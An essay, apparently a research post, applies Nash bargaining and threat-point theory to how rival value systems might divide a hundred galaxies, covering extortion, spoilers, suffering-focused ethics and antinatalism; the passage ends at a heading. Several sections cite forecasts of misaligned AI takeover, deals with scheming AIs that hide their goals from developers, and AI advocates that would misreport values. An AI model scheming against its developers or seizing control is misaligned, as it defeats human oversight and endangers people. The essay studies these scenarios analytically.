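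Suppose Ruth and Sam both value death at 0. Sam's life is worth 10 to him if he follows his own religion and 2 if he has to follow Ruth's. Ruth's life is worth 10 to her if Sam follows her religion and 2 if he follows his own. With a single round, Nash's rule selects a coin toss over Sam's religion, which is worth 6 to each of them. With two rounds, Ruth's modified utility is 10 whatever Sam does, so the outcome of the first round is that Sam follows his own religion. In terms of their actual utilities, that outcome is worth 2 to Ruth and 10 to Sam. Any change would make Sam worse off, so the outcome stays the same in the second round.

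The second round still allows trades. If Ruth and Sam each have a habit that is worth 1 to its owner and −3 to the other person, the first round leaves both habits in place. In the second round, each gains 2 if they both give up their habits.

Another participant in the discussion found a case that the method handles badly. Suppose one user wants to experience, in every detail, what it is like for a second user to suffer. The first user's experiences then contain a copy of the second user. If the first user controls the copy, the new baseline includes its suffering, and the second user can't bargain to remove it. If the copy counts as the second user, the first user may get the opposite of what they wanted. Kosoy hopes that a better theory of what counts as running another person's mind will solve this, but she doesn't have one yet.

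Bargaining twice does not change the outcome of a dispute over galaxies that no present user will ever see. Those galaxies are part of *y*, which the first round holds fixed, so the answer remains 50.

### People who prefer extinction

Some people may prefer the baseline, in which everyone dies, to any agreement the rest would accept. A strict anti-natalist, for example, might regard a universe of unfeeling paperclips as the best outcome available. Since an agreement must leave nobody below the baseline, one such person among billions could prevent any agreement.

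Kosoy accepts that the AI may have to filter out some users. The other participant thinks such users almost certainly exist, and sees no principled rule for deciding whom to exclude. Kosoy proposes instead to discount them partly, by assuming in the first round that *y* is also ideal by their standards, then restoring their full utility functions in the second.

The participant worried that this would sideline altruists who are concerned about vast amounts of future suffering. Kosoy said she would be fine with discounting negative utilitarians, who care above all about reducing suffering, if they would truly stick to their view, but she doubts there are many who would.

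In the galaxies case, this partial discount has the same effect as excluding a view. If we discount the non-use view, its holders assume in the first round that every galaxy will stay untouched whatever happens. They have no reason to object, so the first round gives the expansionists all 100. The second round starts from (100, −100) and can't change the division. Discounting the expansionist view instead leads to *x* = 0, and discounting both leaves the first round with no basis for choosing a number. The whole division therefore depends on who decides which views are outliers.

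### Calling an acceptable outcome worse than death

All of this assumes that the AI knows the users' utility functions, but users have reasons to misreport them. Kosoy suggests giving each user an AI lawyer that makes the best possible case for them, so that nobody gains from being a better negotiator. Dai replies that the lawyers would inherit their clients' incentive to lie, and would describe some acceptable outcomes as worse than death to remove them from the bargain.

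The true baseline is (0, −100). If the expansionists convince everyone that anything below 40 galaxies is worse for them than the AI's future, *dE* becomes 40 and the civilisation uses 70 galaxies instead of 50. If the other side also convinces everyone that it would prefer the AI's future to the use of more than 60 galaxies, the result returns to 50. But if the expansionists insist on at least 70 and the other side on at most 30, no number satisfies both and the AI takes everything.

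Each galaxy of exaggeration gains a party half a galaxy if the talks succeed, but failure leaves it 50 galaxies worse off than the honest deal. An honest party therefore benefits on average from starting to exaggerate if each extra galaxy claimed adds less than one percentage point to the risk of failure. Dai concludes that the risk of everyone dying can't be zero in such a game. A milder default strengthens the incentive to exaggerate, because if failure left a party only 25 galaxies worse off, the threshold would rise to two percentage points.

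Kosoy agrees that the lawyers are not a very satisfactory solution. She suggests reading people's values from brain scans, building perfect lie detectors, or learning from what people did before they had a reason to lie. A cleverly designed procedure might also help, but most known ones rely on payments, which don't seem applicable here.

### An AI that spares people

Kosoy's baseline describes what happens if nobody builds an aligned AI, which may not be what happens if people with different value systems fail to agree. For example, someone who knows how to build an aligned AI might give it their own values. There are also other forecasts of what an unaligned AI would do.

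For any of these forecasts, let *U* be the number of galaxies in use by default and *E* the number put to the expansionists' preferred use. Then *d* = (*E*, −*U*), and with weight *p* on the expansionist view the formula from section four becomes

*x* = *E* + *p*(*U* − *E*).

The weights divide only the galaxies that would have gone to uses neither side values.

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates around a 25% chance of human extinction if misaligned AIs take over, and an expected death toll of about half the people then alive. Many might survive because keeping them alive would probably delay the AIs' industrial expansion by less than a month and take away well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Even slight concern for people could be enough, and Redwood Research guesses there is an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least that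 much.

With 100 billion stars in each galaxy, a billionth of the hundred galaxies is still 10,000 stars, and an AI that values every star equally might not give them up out of slight concern for people. A commenter under the post, who gives at most a 10–15% chance that the AIs would care even a little, illustrates such concern with an AI that values each star it uses at 1000, each living person's death at −1, and a star given to people at 10. It would sacrifice up to eight million stars to save eight billion people, but it would never give them a star to use as they liked.

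On this forecast, the disagreement point for the two views about galaxies stays at almost exactly (0, −100) whether or not people survive. For someone who cares mostly about their own life, an even chance of surviving is a much better fallback than certain death, and it puts them in a stronger position in Kosoy's bargain. An AI that cared enough to leave 20 galaxies for expansionist purposes, while using the other 80 itself, would matter to both kinds of party and would give *d* = (20, −100) and *x* = 60.

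### A race between people

People might also keep control of AI and use it against each other. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers a race between the United States and China in which the winner gets 10,000 units of resources and the loser gets 1. Here, each country's utility is the base-10 logarithm of its resources, so each tenfold increase adds 1 to its utility. A country with probability *q* of winning has an expected utility of 4*q*, the same as it would get from a guaranteed 10^(4*q*) units.

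At even odds, each country would accept anything above 100 units, which leaves 9,800 to bargain over. At odds of 90 to 10, the stronger country would need at least 3,981 and the weaker only 2.5, so the surplus falls to 6,016. Both countries prefer an even split to the race as long as neither's chance of winning exceeds about 92%. Even within that range, Nash's rule with equal weights divides the resources roughly in line with the odds. It gives the stronger country about 78% when its chance of winning is 80%, and about 88% when its chance is 90%.

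Forethought argues that such countries should make a deal early. Today's odds are the best estimate of tomorrow's, but the surplus shrinks as the odds become lopsided. If the odds are even today and will be 90 to 10 tomorrow, waiting reduces the surplus by 3,784 units, whichever side the odds favor.

If the two views about galaxies are in a race for control, an agreement between them creates no surplus. If the expansionists would win with probability *q* and the winner decides everything, then *d* = (100*q*, −100*q*) and *x* = 100*q*. This is the random dictator point from section four, with probabilities of winning in place of credences. An agreement removes the uncertainty, but because both views are linear, neither side does better on average by agreeing than by waiting for the race to be decided.

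### AIs that trade

An AI might prefer a deal to a risky attempt at taking over. A commenter under *Making deals with early schemers*, a post about AIs that hide their real goals from their developers, argues that some of these AIs would accept a tiny fraction of all future resources, because additional resources soon lose their value to them. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* gives a more cautious estimate, a less than 80% chance that there will be a large and clearly recognisable range of deals that both sides would accept. People would also have to find a way to make promises that an AI could believe.

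Suppose an AI accepts 10 galaxies and leaves 90 to people. If the expansionists would control all 90, *d* = (90, −100) and the bargain between the two views gives *x* = 95. If each view would control 45, *d* = (45, −55) and *x* = 50. The baseline therefore depends on who would own what people keep, as well as on whether AIs will trade.

### Settlement by aliens

Even if humanity went extinct without a successor, other civilisations might use the galaxies. *Other civilizations would recover 84% of our cosmic resources* estimates the share of humanity's potential resources that would go to other civilisations if humanity never expanded. The best guess is 84%, and a more conservative estimate is 64%.

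Both figures depend on a decision theory in which, when we choose, we should also count what our exact copies elsewhere in the universe will do. Worlds with many civilisations contain more copies of us, so they count for more. If we count only what our own choice causes, the claim that others would take most of the resources is mostly wrong. Two parties could therefore agree about where aliens are likely to be and still disagree about the baseline.

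If aliens would take 84 of the hundred galaxies for purposes neither side values, *d* = (0, −84) and *x* = 42. With the conservative estimate, *x* = 32. If the aliens' purposes were as good as the expansionists' own, *d* would be (84, −84) and *x* would be 84.

These results assume that the civilisation can keep aliens out of a galaxy without using it. If it can't, aliens will also take 84% of the galaxies that an agreement leaves unused. If the civilisation uses *x* galaxies, the total in use is then 84 + 0.16*x*, which is more than the default of 84 for any *x* above zero. If the aliens' purposes are worthless to the expansionists, the non-use view has a veto again, although most of the galaxies still end up in use.

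*What are the strategic implications if aliens and Earth* argues that if aliens would create as much value as humanity, a takeover by an expanding AI is much worse than plain extinction, because the AI would shut the aliens out. Both views about galaxies rank the outcomes this way. Plain extinction would be worth 84 to one and −84 to the other, while the takeover would be worth 0 and −100 respectively.

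### Forecasts as claims to shares

The table shows how much the number of galaxies in use depends on the forecast.

| What happens without an agreement | *d* | Galaxies used, equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction, galaxies untouched | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Extinction, aliens take 84 for purposes neither side values | (0, −84) | 42 |
| AI uses all 100 for its own purposes, with or without human survivors | (0, −100) | 50 |
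| AI uses 80 and leaves 20 for expansionist purposes | (20, −100) | 60 |
| Race that the expansionists win with probability 0.7 | (70, −70) | 70 |
| AI trades for 10, expansionists control 90 | (90, −100) | 95 |

Since nobody knows which of these futures would occur, the baseline has to be an average weighted by their probabilities. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an AI uses everything for its own purposes, worth (0, −100), and a 50% chance that expansionists keep control and use 80 galaxies, worth (80, −80). Then *d* = (40, −90) and *x* = 65. More generally, if the second future has probability *q*, the rule selects 50 + 30*q* galaxies, so each increase of ten percentage points in *q* adds three galaxies.

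Both views rank the second future above the first. Yet people with the non-use view get fewer galaxies in the bargain whenever someone shows that the second future is more likely, because that future improves the expansionists' fallback by 80 and the non-use side's by only 20. This gives the non-use side a reason to dispute evidence that AI is safer than people feared, which would normally be good news for everyone.

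Honest disagreement about the odds can also prevent a deal. If both sides believe that they have a 70% chance of winning a race for the galaxies, the expansionists will insist on getting at least 70% of them, and the other side will insist that the expansionists get at most 30%. Forethought's two countries could make much larger errors and still reach a deal. Even if each believed that it had a 90% chance of winning, each would accept 3,981 of the 10,000 units available. Mistaken forecasts are most dangerous to a deal when the parties' values are linear and opposed.

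It would be hard to hold anyone to account for a biased forecast, because a successful agreement prevents the default from happening, so nobody learns who was right. For wagers on moral questions, Forethought suggests that the parties agree in advance on an AI model and the wording of a question, and accept the answer as binding. Parties could set the baseline the same way. Forethought acknowledges that they would then have to negotiate over the model and wording. In a negotiation over the baseline, they would also know how much of a galaxy they would gain from each percentage point.

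## Threats and fair starting points

The parties to a negotiation can change the default, meaning the outcome expected if talks fail, by preparing to do damage in that event. Misreporting one's values, discussed in section five, changes only what others believe about the default. With equal weights, Nash's rule puts *x* = (*dE* − *dN*)/2 galaxies in use. The expansionists therefore gain half a galaxy when their own fallback improves by one galaxy. They gain just as much when the other side's fallback gets worse by one, which is often easier to bring about.

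### Choosing a fallback for its effect on the deal

In 1950 Nash took the disagreement point as given, but *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1953) lets the parties choose it. *Cooperative Strategic Games* (Kohlberg and Neyman 2017) describes the procedure in two stages. First, each party declares what it will do if talks fail, and these actions together determine the disagreement point. The parties then agree on an outcome on the Pareto frontier that fairly shares the gains over the disagreement point. Each party knows how the second stage works, so it chooses its fallback action for the effect on the final deal. The threat point is the disagreement point at which neither party could get a better deal by declaring something else.

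The procedure assumes that the parties can bind themselves. In *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues 1994), the record of a Nobel seminar, Harsanyi explains that players in a cooperative game can make irrevocable threats as well as enforceable agreements. The first stage is purely competitive, even when the parties have much to gain from cooperating. The deal will be on the frontier whatever threats they declare, so a threat that improves the deal for one party makes it worse for the other.

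If the two players can pay each other and value money equally, player 1 gets (*s* + *m*)/2 and player 2 gets (*s* − *m*)/2. Here *s* is the largest total they can produce, and *m* is the lead that player 1 can secure when each player tries only to finish ahead of the other.

Kohlberg and Neyman apply this to a game in which player 1 chooses a row and player 2 a column. The top row gives payoffs of (2, 1) or (−1, −2), and the bottom row gives (−2, −1) or (1, 2). Choosing the top row puts player 1 exactly 1 ahead, whatever player 2 does. This gives player 1 an advantage, even though the possible payoffs are symmetric and each player can guarantee an average of 0. With *s* = 3 and *m* = 1, player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 1.

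The formula can result in very large payments. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice and Bob each own $10,000, and Alice can press a button that costs her $500 and destroys all of Bob's money. She demands $1,000. The largest total is $20,000, and pressing the button would put her $9,500 ahead of Bob, so the formula gives her $14,750 and Bob $5,250. Bob would have to pay $4,750, nearly five times what she demanded.

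### Worse than no deal

A threat can leave its target worse off than if nobody had negotiated. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* gives an example with the payoffs below, where player 1's payoff is listed first. The action labels are only for convenience.

| | Player 2 helps | Player 2 keeps to own goals | Player 2 does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 helps | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | −4, 2 |
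| Player 1 keeps to own goals | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |

Without an agreement, each player would pursue their own goals and get 3, since neither could do better by switching alone. With (3, 3) as the baseline, Nash's rule selects (4, 4), where both help.

Now let the players choose their fallbacks. Player 2 declares that it will do harm, which would cost player 2 one unit compared with (3, 3) and player 1 six. Player 1's best reply is to keep to its own goals, because helping would only lower its fallback from −3 to −4. The threat point is therefore (−3, 2). The relevant part of the frontier runs from (2, 5) to (4, 4), where player 2 gets 6 − *u*/2 if player 1 gets *u*. Nash's rule maximises

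(*u* + 3)(6 − *u*/2 − 2),

which is largest at *u* = 2.5. Player 1 gets 2.5 and player 2 gets 4.75. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* prints this solution as (5.5, 2.75) because it measures the payoffs from the threat point. In the original payoffs, player 1 ends up half a unit below the 3 it would have had with no deal and no threats.

If the talks did fail, player 2 would rather pursue its own goals and get 3 than do harm and get 2, so its threat works only if it has already committed to carrying it out. The paper doubts that the threat point suits bargaining between people, insofar as they can't make such commitments credible. That inability may not protect people for long. Forethought expects that superintelligence could make iron-clad contracts possible, and the same technology might let people bind themselves to threats.

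The paper also finds it reasonable that rational agents would refuse to give in to coercion, and would therefore not measure their gains from a threatened outcome. Nash's axioms support the opposite conclusion. Under one of them, taking options away from a player can't make the game more valuable to that player, so gaining an option, even a new way to hurt the other side, can't make it less valuable.

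### A threat over the galaxies

Suppose again that each side controls 50 of the hundred galaxies, so that *d* = (50, −50) and the civilisation uses 50. Now suppose the expansionists can commit to a different fallback, which is worth nothing to them and −200 on the non-use view, twice as bad as using every galaxy. Then *d* = (0, −200) and *x* = 100, so the non-use side gives up all its galaxies to prevent an outcome that the expansionists don't want either.

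With weight *p* on the expansionist view, the formula from section four can be rearranged as

*x* = (1 − *p*)*dE* + *p*(−*dN*).

A threat that lowers the expansionists' own fallback by *c* and the other side's by *h* therefore changes the number of galaxies in use by *ph* − (1 − *p*)*c*, as long as the result stays between 0 and 100. Here *c* is 50 and *h* is 150. At equal weights, the threat gains the expansionists 50 galaxies. If their weight were 0.1, it would reduce their share from 50 to 20, because a party with little weight depends mostly on its own fallback.

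The non-use side can't make a matching threat, since nothing in the example is worth less than 0 on the expansionist view. If it could impose an outcome worth −100 on that view, the disagreement point would be (−100, −200) and the civilisation would use 50 galaxies, the same number as before anyone made threats. But a breakdown would now leave each side 150 worse off than the agreement. Before the threats, it would have left neither side worse off.

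### Threats and offers

To exclude threats, one could measure gains from what would happen if nobody made any, but deciding which proposals are threats already requires a baseline. In his 1969 essay *Coercion*, the philosopher Robert Nozick held that a threat makes someone's situation worse than it would be in the normal and expected course of events, while an offer makes it better. He gave the example of a slave owner who beats a slave every morning and says he will stop if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires. Where the two standards differ, Nozick used the course of events that the recipient would prefer, so he counted the slave owner's proposal as a threat.

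Armstrong (2016) defines extortion more formally in *Extortion and trade negotiations*. The extorter can accept the default or make a threat. If the victim resists, the extorter can carry out the threat or back down. The victim's surrender must be the extorter's best outcome and worse than the default for the victim. Carrying out the threat must be worse for the extorter than backing down or never having made it, and must leave the victim worse off than under the default. This last condition separates extortion from ordinary trade, where each side's threat is to walk away.

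Player 2's threat to do harm meets every condition if the default is (3, 3), where player 1's payoff is listed first. The payoffs are (2.5, 4.75) if player 1 surrenders and (−3, 2) if player 2 carries out the threat. But if the default is (−3, 2), player 1's surrender benefits both players and looks like a trade.

People disagree about real defaults in the same way. Armstrong writes that during the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans took the default to be a Cuba without nuclear missiles, while the Soviets took it to be that countries could station missiles on their allies' territory, as the Americans did in Turkey. In a pay dispute, a union may take the company's long-standing wages as the default, while the managers start from what keeps the company profitable. Armstrong also asks whether two people who will die unless they trade food for water should treat both dying as their default,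 when neither would let that happen.

A commenter under *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* points out that "do nothing" fails as a general baseline when someone has a duty to act. A bystander who will save a drowning child only for $1,000 seems to be blackmailing the parent, even though the bystander would otherwise do nothing. When firefighters strike, the city and the union may each accuse the other of endangering people.

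Another possible test is whether the target would do better if known never to give in. If player 2 knew that player 1 would ignore threats, it would have no reason to make one, and they could agree on (4, 4). But a customer known never to respond to offers would only miss good trades. This test is useful because it doesn't require a moral baseline, but it requires a forecast of what the other side would have done instead. Such forecasts are hard to check in the galaxies example. Expansionists who announce that they will use 80 galaxies may simply want to use them, or may be exaggerating their plans to win concessions, and the non-use side would see the same preparations in both cases.

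Armstrong thinks having a known default matters more than having exactly the right one, because people can adjust their expectations to it. That is plausible for repeated negotiations, such as those over wages, but people who divide the galaxies only once can't adjust afterwards.

### Buchanan, Gauthier and Rawls

Political philosophers have faced the same problem in asking what people would agree to if they had no government. In *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), the economist James Buchanan starts from anarchy. People divide their efforts between producing goods, taking other people's and defending their own, until nobody can gain by changing how they divide their efforts. He calls the result the natural distribution. Everyone can then gain from an agreement to disarm, and each person's share of the gains is added to what they had in anarchy.

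Suppose two farmers can each grow 10 sacks of grain. In anarchy the stronger ends up with 9 and the weaker with 3, and they lose the other 8 to raiding and guarding. If they measure from this natural distribution and split the 8 sacks equally, they get 13 and 7. The weaker farmer could get even less in Nash's threat game. If the stronger farmer could commit to burning the weaker one's crop if they don't agree, the fallback would be 8 and 0, and an equal split of the remaining 12 sacks would give them 14 and 6.

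Buchanan's starting point excludes threats that nobody would carry out, but it includes what people gain through actual violence. He accepted that the agreement might resemble a contract of slavery, in which the weak work for the strong and keep a little more than they need to survive.

David Gauthier objected to this in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). His starting point excludes whatever a person has gained by making others worse off than they would have been without any interaction, unless the person did so to avoid becoming worse off themselves. The farmers therefore start from (10, 10). Gauthier also argued that rational people wouldn't keep an agreement based on force, because once the stronger farmer has disarmed, the weaker has no reason to keep handing over 3 sacks. This is a good argument if rearming is hard, but otherwise the prospect of new raids may be reason enough.

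The stronger farmer also needs a reason to accept Gauthier's starting point. In this example, 10 sacks are better than the 9 that raiding would yield. But a farmer who could keep 12 after the fighting would lose by accepting it, and an appeal to what people would have agreed to under fairer conditions might not persuade them.

Gauthier's test is also difficult to apply to galaxies. The expansionists would use all 100 if the non-use side didn't exist, and nobody would use any if the expansionists didn't exist. If each side's baseline is what would happen without the other, then *d* = (100, 0), and no number of used galaxies leaves both sides at least that well off.

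John Rawls rejected bargaining from strength in *A Theory of Justice*, arguing that dividing things according to threat advantage is not a conception of justice. He used Richard Braithwaite's example of a pianist and a trumpeter who live next door to each other and must share their evenings for practice. Each would rather play alone than have the other play alone. But the trumpeter would prefer both of them playing at once to silence, while the pianist would prefer silence. Braithwaite's solution gives the trumpeter 26 evenings for every 17 of the pianist's, because the trumpeter minds the noise less.

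In his own theory, people choose principles without knowing who they are, so nobody can exploit a strong position. This removes threats but brings back section two's problem of finding scales on which to compare the parties' utilities.

### Boundaries as a baseline

Physical and social boundaries might provide a starting point without a full theory of justice. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, argues that utility theory lacks a concept of the boundaries that living systems maintain, such as a cell's membrane, a person's skin or a country's border. He suggests using them to select the disagreement point, so that if talks fail, each party does as it likes within its own boundary and leaves the other's intact. People often know where these boundaries are before they negotiate, and a party can't move the baseline by threatening to invade.

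For the farmers, this again gives (10, 10). For the galaxies, someone first has to decide who owns places that nobody has reached. Even if each side has undisputed ownership of 50 galaxies, boundaries don't rule out the threat described earlier, because the expansionists could do something worth −200 on the non-use view entirely inside their own galaxies. Boundaries protect people who care mainly about what happens to themselves and their property, but the non-use view is about what happens everywhere.

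### Making threats useless

One could instead design a division rule that doesn't reward threats, and a researcher who writes as Diffractor has tried to. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* explains why earlier rules for players who can pay each other do reward them. These rules are based on a hypothetical split of the players into two coalitions, each trying to maximise its own utility minus the other's. A coalition can therefore gain from any new way to hurt its opponents, as Alice did with her button.

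Diffractor requires the result to stay the same when the players are given such buttons and lose nothing by pressing them. Diffractor starts with two players who can pay each other, calculates how they would fare if each in turn had the initiative, and averages the results. For larger groups, Diffractor treats each coalition and its opponents as two players, and gives each person the average amount they add when people join a coalition in random order. Where money isn't available, weights on the parties' utilities serve as exchange rates.

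Suppose Alice can do something that gains her $10 and costs Bob $100. Under the earlier formula, *s* = 0 and *m* = 110, so Bob would have to pay her $55 not to do it. Under Diffractor's rule he pays about $10, the amount she gives up, and he wouldn't pay more if the act were more harmful to him. The −200 threat over the galaxies would also achieve nothing. For two parties, Diffractor's solution is at least as good for each as the random dictator point, and with equal weights that point is already on the frontier, at 50 galaxies.

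To get this protection, Diffractor has to give up a condition in Nash's axioms, that more options never hurt a player. The rule may also hurt honest sellers. A baker with a loaf he would otherwise throw away could get hardly anything for it, because the rule treats his refusal to sell like a threat that gains him nothing. He could avoid this by agreeing on a price before he bakes, when refusing a deal would still save him the cost of the ingredients.

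The theory also has gaps. Diffractor's proof that the solution is the only one with the desired properties covers only a simple case, where one player acts and the other can only pay. Some games have several solutions, so the players may still have to bargain over which to use. Conditional threats are the hardest problem, because a promise to reward someone for certain actions can have the same form as a promise to spare them harm if they comply.

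### Spoilers

Threats can become more valuable as the number of parties grows. Kohlberg and Neyman extend Nash's threat game to many players and consider a player who decides whether everyone gets 1 unit or nothing. With only one other player, this player gains nothing extra from that power, since using it would hurt both equally. With four players in total, this player gets 1.5 of the 4 units and the others get about 0.83 each. In a very large group, this player gets a quarter of everything the group produces.

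Two people's positions are together worth 42% of the output if both must approve, but only 8.5% if approval from either is enough. A civilisation worried about spoilers could therefore reduce the threat considerably by not giving anyone a sole veto. Punishment also reduces it. If the expected penalty for wrecking the project is a fraction *c* of the lost output, the value of the spoiler's position is multiplied by (1 − *c*)², so a penalty of half the damage removes three quarters of the value.

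### Side deals without threats

Excluding every threat doesn't guarantee a stable baseline, because some parties may do better by making a deal among themselves. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* shows this with three players whose choices all contribute to everyone's utility. If they all pursue their own goals, players 1 and 2 get 5 each and player 3 gets 15, because the others' separate projects benefit player 3. But if players 1 and 2 switch to a project they have in common, they get 8 each, and player 3 gets at most 5.

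One agreement, worth (6, 6, 17), improves on the no-deal outcome for everyone. Players 1 and 2 would reject it because they can get 8 each without player 3. Player 3 would insist on at least 15, and no available outcome is worth (8, 8, 15). So no stable agreement leaves everyone at least as well off as they would be with no deal. Players 1 and 2 would only be stopping something that helped player 3 by accident, which isn't a threat. The paper calls this strong evidence that the no-deal equilibrium may be the wrong disagreement point.

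In another of its examples, a stable agreement exists but Nash's rule doesn't select it. Each of three players would get 3 alone. Players 1 and 2 can help each other and player 3, who can do little for them in return. Nash's rule gives the three players about (4.33, 4.33, 5.67), but players 1 and 2 could get 5 each by leaving player 3 out. The division (5, 5, 3) would be stable.

The paper proposes a baseline that allows for side deals but not for spite. Each player assumes that the others will form whichever groups are worst for it, but that every group will choose an efficient compromise for its own members. In the first example, this lowers player 3's fallback from 15 to 5, so the baseline is (5, 5, 5). A stable agreement, (8, 8, 5), is then at least as good as the baseline for everyone. But Nash's rule still selects (7, 7, 11) from this baseline instead of the stable agreement, and players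 1 and 2 would again leave.

A better baseline may therefore not be enough. Ray and Vohra (2024) subtract the disagreement point from each party's payoff, as in Nash's rule, but use what a subgroup could get by itself only to limit which agreements are acceptable. In the second example, this would mean measuring gains from (3, 3, 3) and ruling out any division that players 1 and 2 could improve on by themselves.

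### What threats could cost

Threats can do damage even when everyone gives in to them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* suggests that people with the correct moral view may be less willing than others to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to extortion even if no one carries out a threat. The non-use side lost all 50 of its galaxies this way.

Threats that people do carry out could do far more harm, especially on views that give more weight to bad things than to good ones. Suppose a galaxy put to its best use is worth 1 and a galaxy used to carry out a threat is worth −100. If 99 galaxies go to the best use and one to a threat, the total is −1.

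Views on which value has an upper limit can be vulnerable to threats too. One such view totals goods and bads separately, with goods adding at most 1 and bads subtracting at most 1. In a large enough cosmos, a small share of the resources could be enough to reach either limit. If both were reached, the future would be worth about 0 however well people used the rest. Forethought is more optimistic about bounded views that weigh goods and bads together and don't give the bads much extra weight. On those views, a mostly great future still seems likely if the threats that are carried out use only a small share of resources.

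Forethought concludes that people should try hard to prevent such threats, even if this requires considerable sacrifices, but admits it has not studied the subject closely. Public writing on it is scarce, partly because learning about threats can make them more likely. Forethought is also not confident that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would last. For instance, in the galaxies example, expansionists who could get all 100 galaxies by threatening the other side would get only 50 under a ban, so they would have to be persuaded to give up the other 50.

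## Value systems that count resource use as bad

People hold the non-use view, written so far as −*x*, for different reasons, and those reasons affect which deals they would accept. *No Easy Eutopia* notes that from certain environmentalist or suffering-focused perspectives, widespread settlement of other star systems might be a moral catastrophe under any system of allocation. Forethought contrasts these with views on which a planet of flourishing lives is better than the barren rock it replaces. This is a sign dispute, meaning that the two sides disagree about whether resource use is good or bad, not only about how much it matters.

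### Suffering that happiness can't make up for

Suffering-focused ethics covers moral views that give special importance to preventing suffering, though most people who hold them also care about other things. *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016) presents a thought experiment in which a traveller can either visit a planet of 1,000 miserable beings and help them live happily, or visit an empty planet and create 1,000,000 happy beings. Many people would help the miserable beings first, even though the empty planet offers a thousand times as many happy lives.

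Another case offers a choice between a painless death now and a week of the worst possible torture followed by forty years of simulated bliss. Some people would choose to die. Others would accept the torture, but it doesn't follow that they may make the same trade for someone else. A person on a beach might reasonably walk barefoot over hot sand to reach the sea. But a computer could create separate moments of experience, with no memory or anticipation linking them. It is much less clear that we should use 10% of its capacity for painful moments on hot sand so that the other 90% can produce happy moments of swimming, because whoever feels the pain would never enjoy the swim.

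In a civilisation spread over a hundred galaxies, most of those who suffered would not be the ones who flourished, so it would resemble the computer more than the beach. I think this is the best argument for giving suffering extra weight in decisions about the cosmos. *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (Vinding, 2020) adds that if we walked past a house where someone was in torment and we could safely help, hardly anything would seem more important. Vinding asks whether it should matter how near the suffering is to us.

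These cases support making suffering a priority, but an objection to using galaxies also requires a forecast of how that use would affect suffering. *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (Tomasik, 2011) estimates a roughly 70% chance that space settlement would cause more suffering than it prevents. Settlers might spread wild animals, most of which die in pain soon after birth. They might simulate evolution or warfare in enough detail that the simulated creatures suffer, or run useful algorithms that resemble the pain programs in our brains. They might also rescue alien animals from misery. But life on a planet captures only a tiny fraction of its star's energy, and a civilisation that captured more could run far more minds, some of them suffering. The estimate leaves out happiness, so an expansionist could accept it and still favour settlement.

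The forecast also depends on who else might use the galaxies. In one of Tomasik's calculations, a region settled by aliens contains 1 unit of suffering, and a region settled by humane people contains 0.5. If there is an even chance that humane values lose control and the result is as bad as alien settlement, human expansion causes 0.75 units on average, so it reduces suffering only if the chance that aliens would otherwise settle the region is above 75%. Tomasik finds it hard to be that confident. Section five's best guess is that other civilisations would take 84% of humanity's potential resources, which would exceed this threshold, but its conservative estimate of 64% would not. New evidence about aliens could therefore change whether someone who cares only about suffering favours human expansion.

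### The harm of coming into existence

In *Every Conceivable Harm*, Benatar defends antinatalism, the view that creating people is wrong, by arguing that pain and pleasure are asymmetric. Pain is bad and pleasure is good, but the absence of pain is good even if nobody enjoys it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if it deprives someone. He points out that we are rightly sad about distant people who suffer, but "need not shed any tears for absent happy people on uninhabited planets".

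Benatar concludes that never existing has an advantage over existing because it avoids pain, while existing has no advantage over never existing because someone who never exists doesn't miss the pleasure. Coming into existence is then a harm even if the life contains far more pleasure than pain. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz objects that we need to know how large the goods and bads are before we can draw this conclusion. Benatar replies that their size makes no difference if only one side has an advantage. This follows from his premises, but an expansionist can reject the premise that missing out on pleasure by never existing is no worse than having it. Benatar defends this premise by arguing that it best explains why we seem to have a duty not to create miserable people but no duty to create happy ones.

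In *The Philosophy to End All Philosophy*, Häyry and Sukenick (2024) argue, without relying on this asymmetry, that if a family line continues, someone in it will eventually have a truly miserable life. Even if the chance were one in a thousand for each person, the chance of at least one such life among 5,000 descendants would be over 99%. A hundred settled galaxies would hold far more people than that. But by the same reasoning, a long enough line will also include someone with a superb life, so the argument supports a ban on settlement only if good lives can't compensate for the miserable ones.

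Visser (2018), in *Keeping our eggs in earth's basket*, applies antinatalism to space settlement. Visser argues that settlement would probably help humanity last longer and so lead to more suffering, and concludes that international space law should prohibit it.

### Leaving other worlds as nature

Some people want to leave other worlds alone even if nobody would suffer there. One reason, which the philosopher Joseph Gottlieb (2023) attributes to Stoner in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, is that we should not disturb objects of scientific value. Gottlieb thinks the possibility that settlement could protect humanity from extinction outweighs this reason.

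The scientific argument also supports preserving only some worlds, because researchers might learn a great deal from the first thousand untouched planets of a certain type and very little from the next billion. Someone who wants to preserve all of them has to say that an untouched world is valuable in itself. A conservationist could add that building over a world destroys something irreplaceable, while people could flourish using only a few. That is persuasive to anyone who would be content with a small utopia, but an expansionist who values the hundredth galaxy as much as the first would think preservation sacrifices an enormous amount of value.

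Conservationists and suffering reducers agree about barren galaxies but may disagree about those with life. If alien planets were full of suffering animals, some suffering reducers would support what the philosopher David Pearce calls "cosmic rescue missions". Tomasik expects environmentalists to oppose them.

### What exactly people object to

Two of these objections differ in whether they apply to a galaxy full of machines that feel nothing. Conservationists would object to it, because they object to any use of resources. People concerned only with suffering would not, and Benatar's asymmetry gives no reason to object either.

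Others might object only to taking part themselves. Häyry and Sukenick write that parents are guilty of creating their descendants' misery, and someone who wanted only to avoid such guilt could have no children and ignore what everyone else did. Similarly, people who object only to the use of their own share of resources can leave it unused. Visser's proposed prohibition, by contrast, covers everyone's actions.

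### Why ten untouched galaxies are not a share

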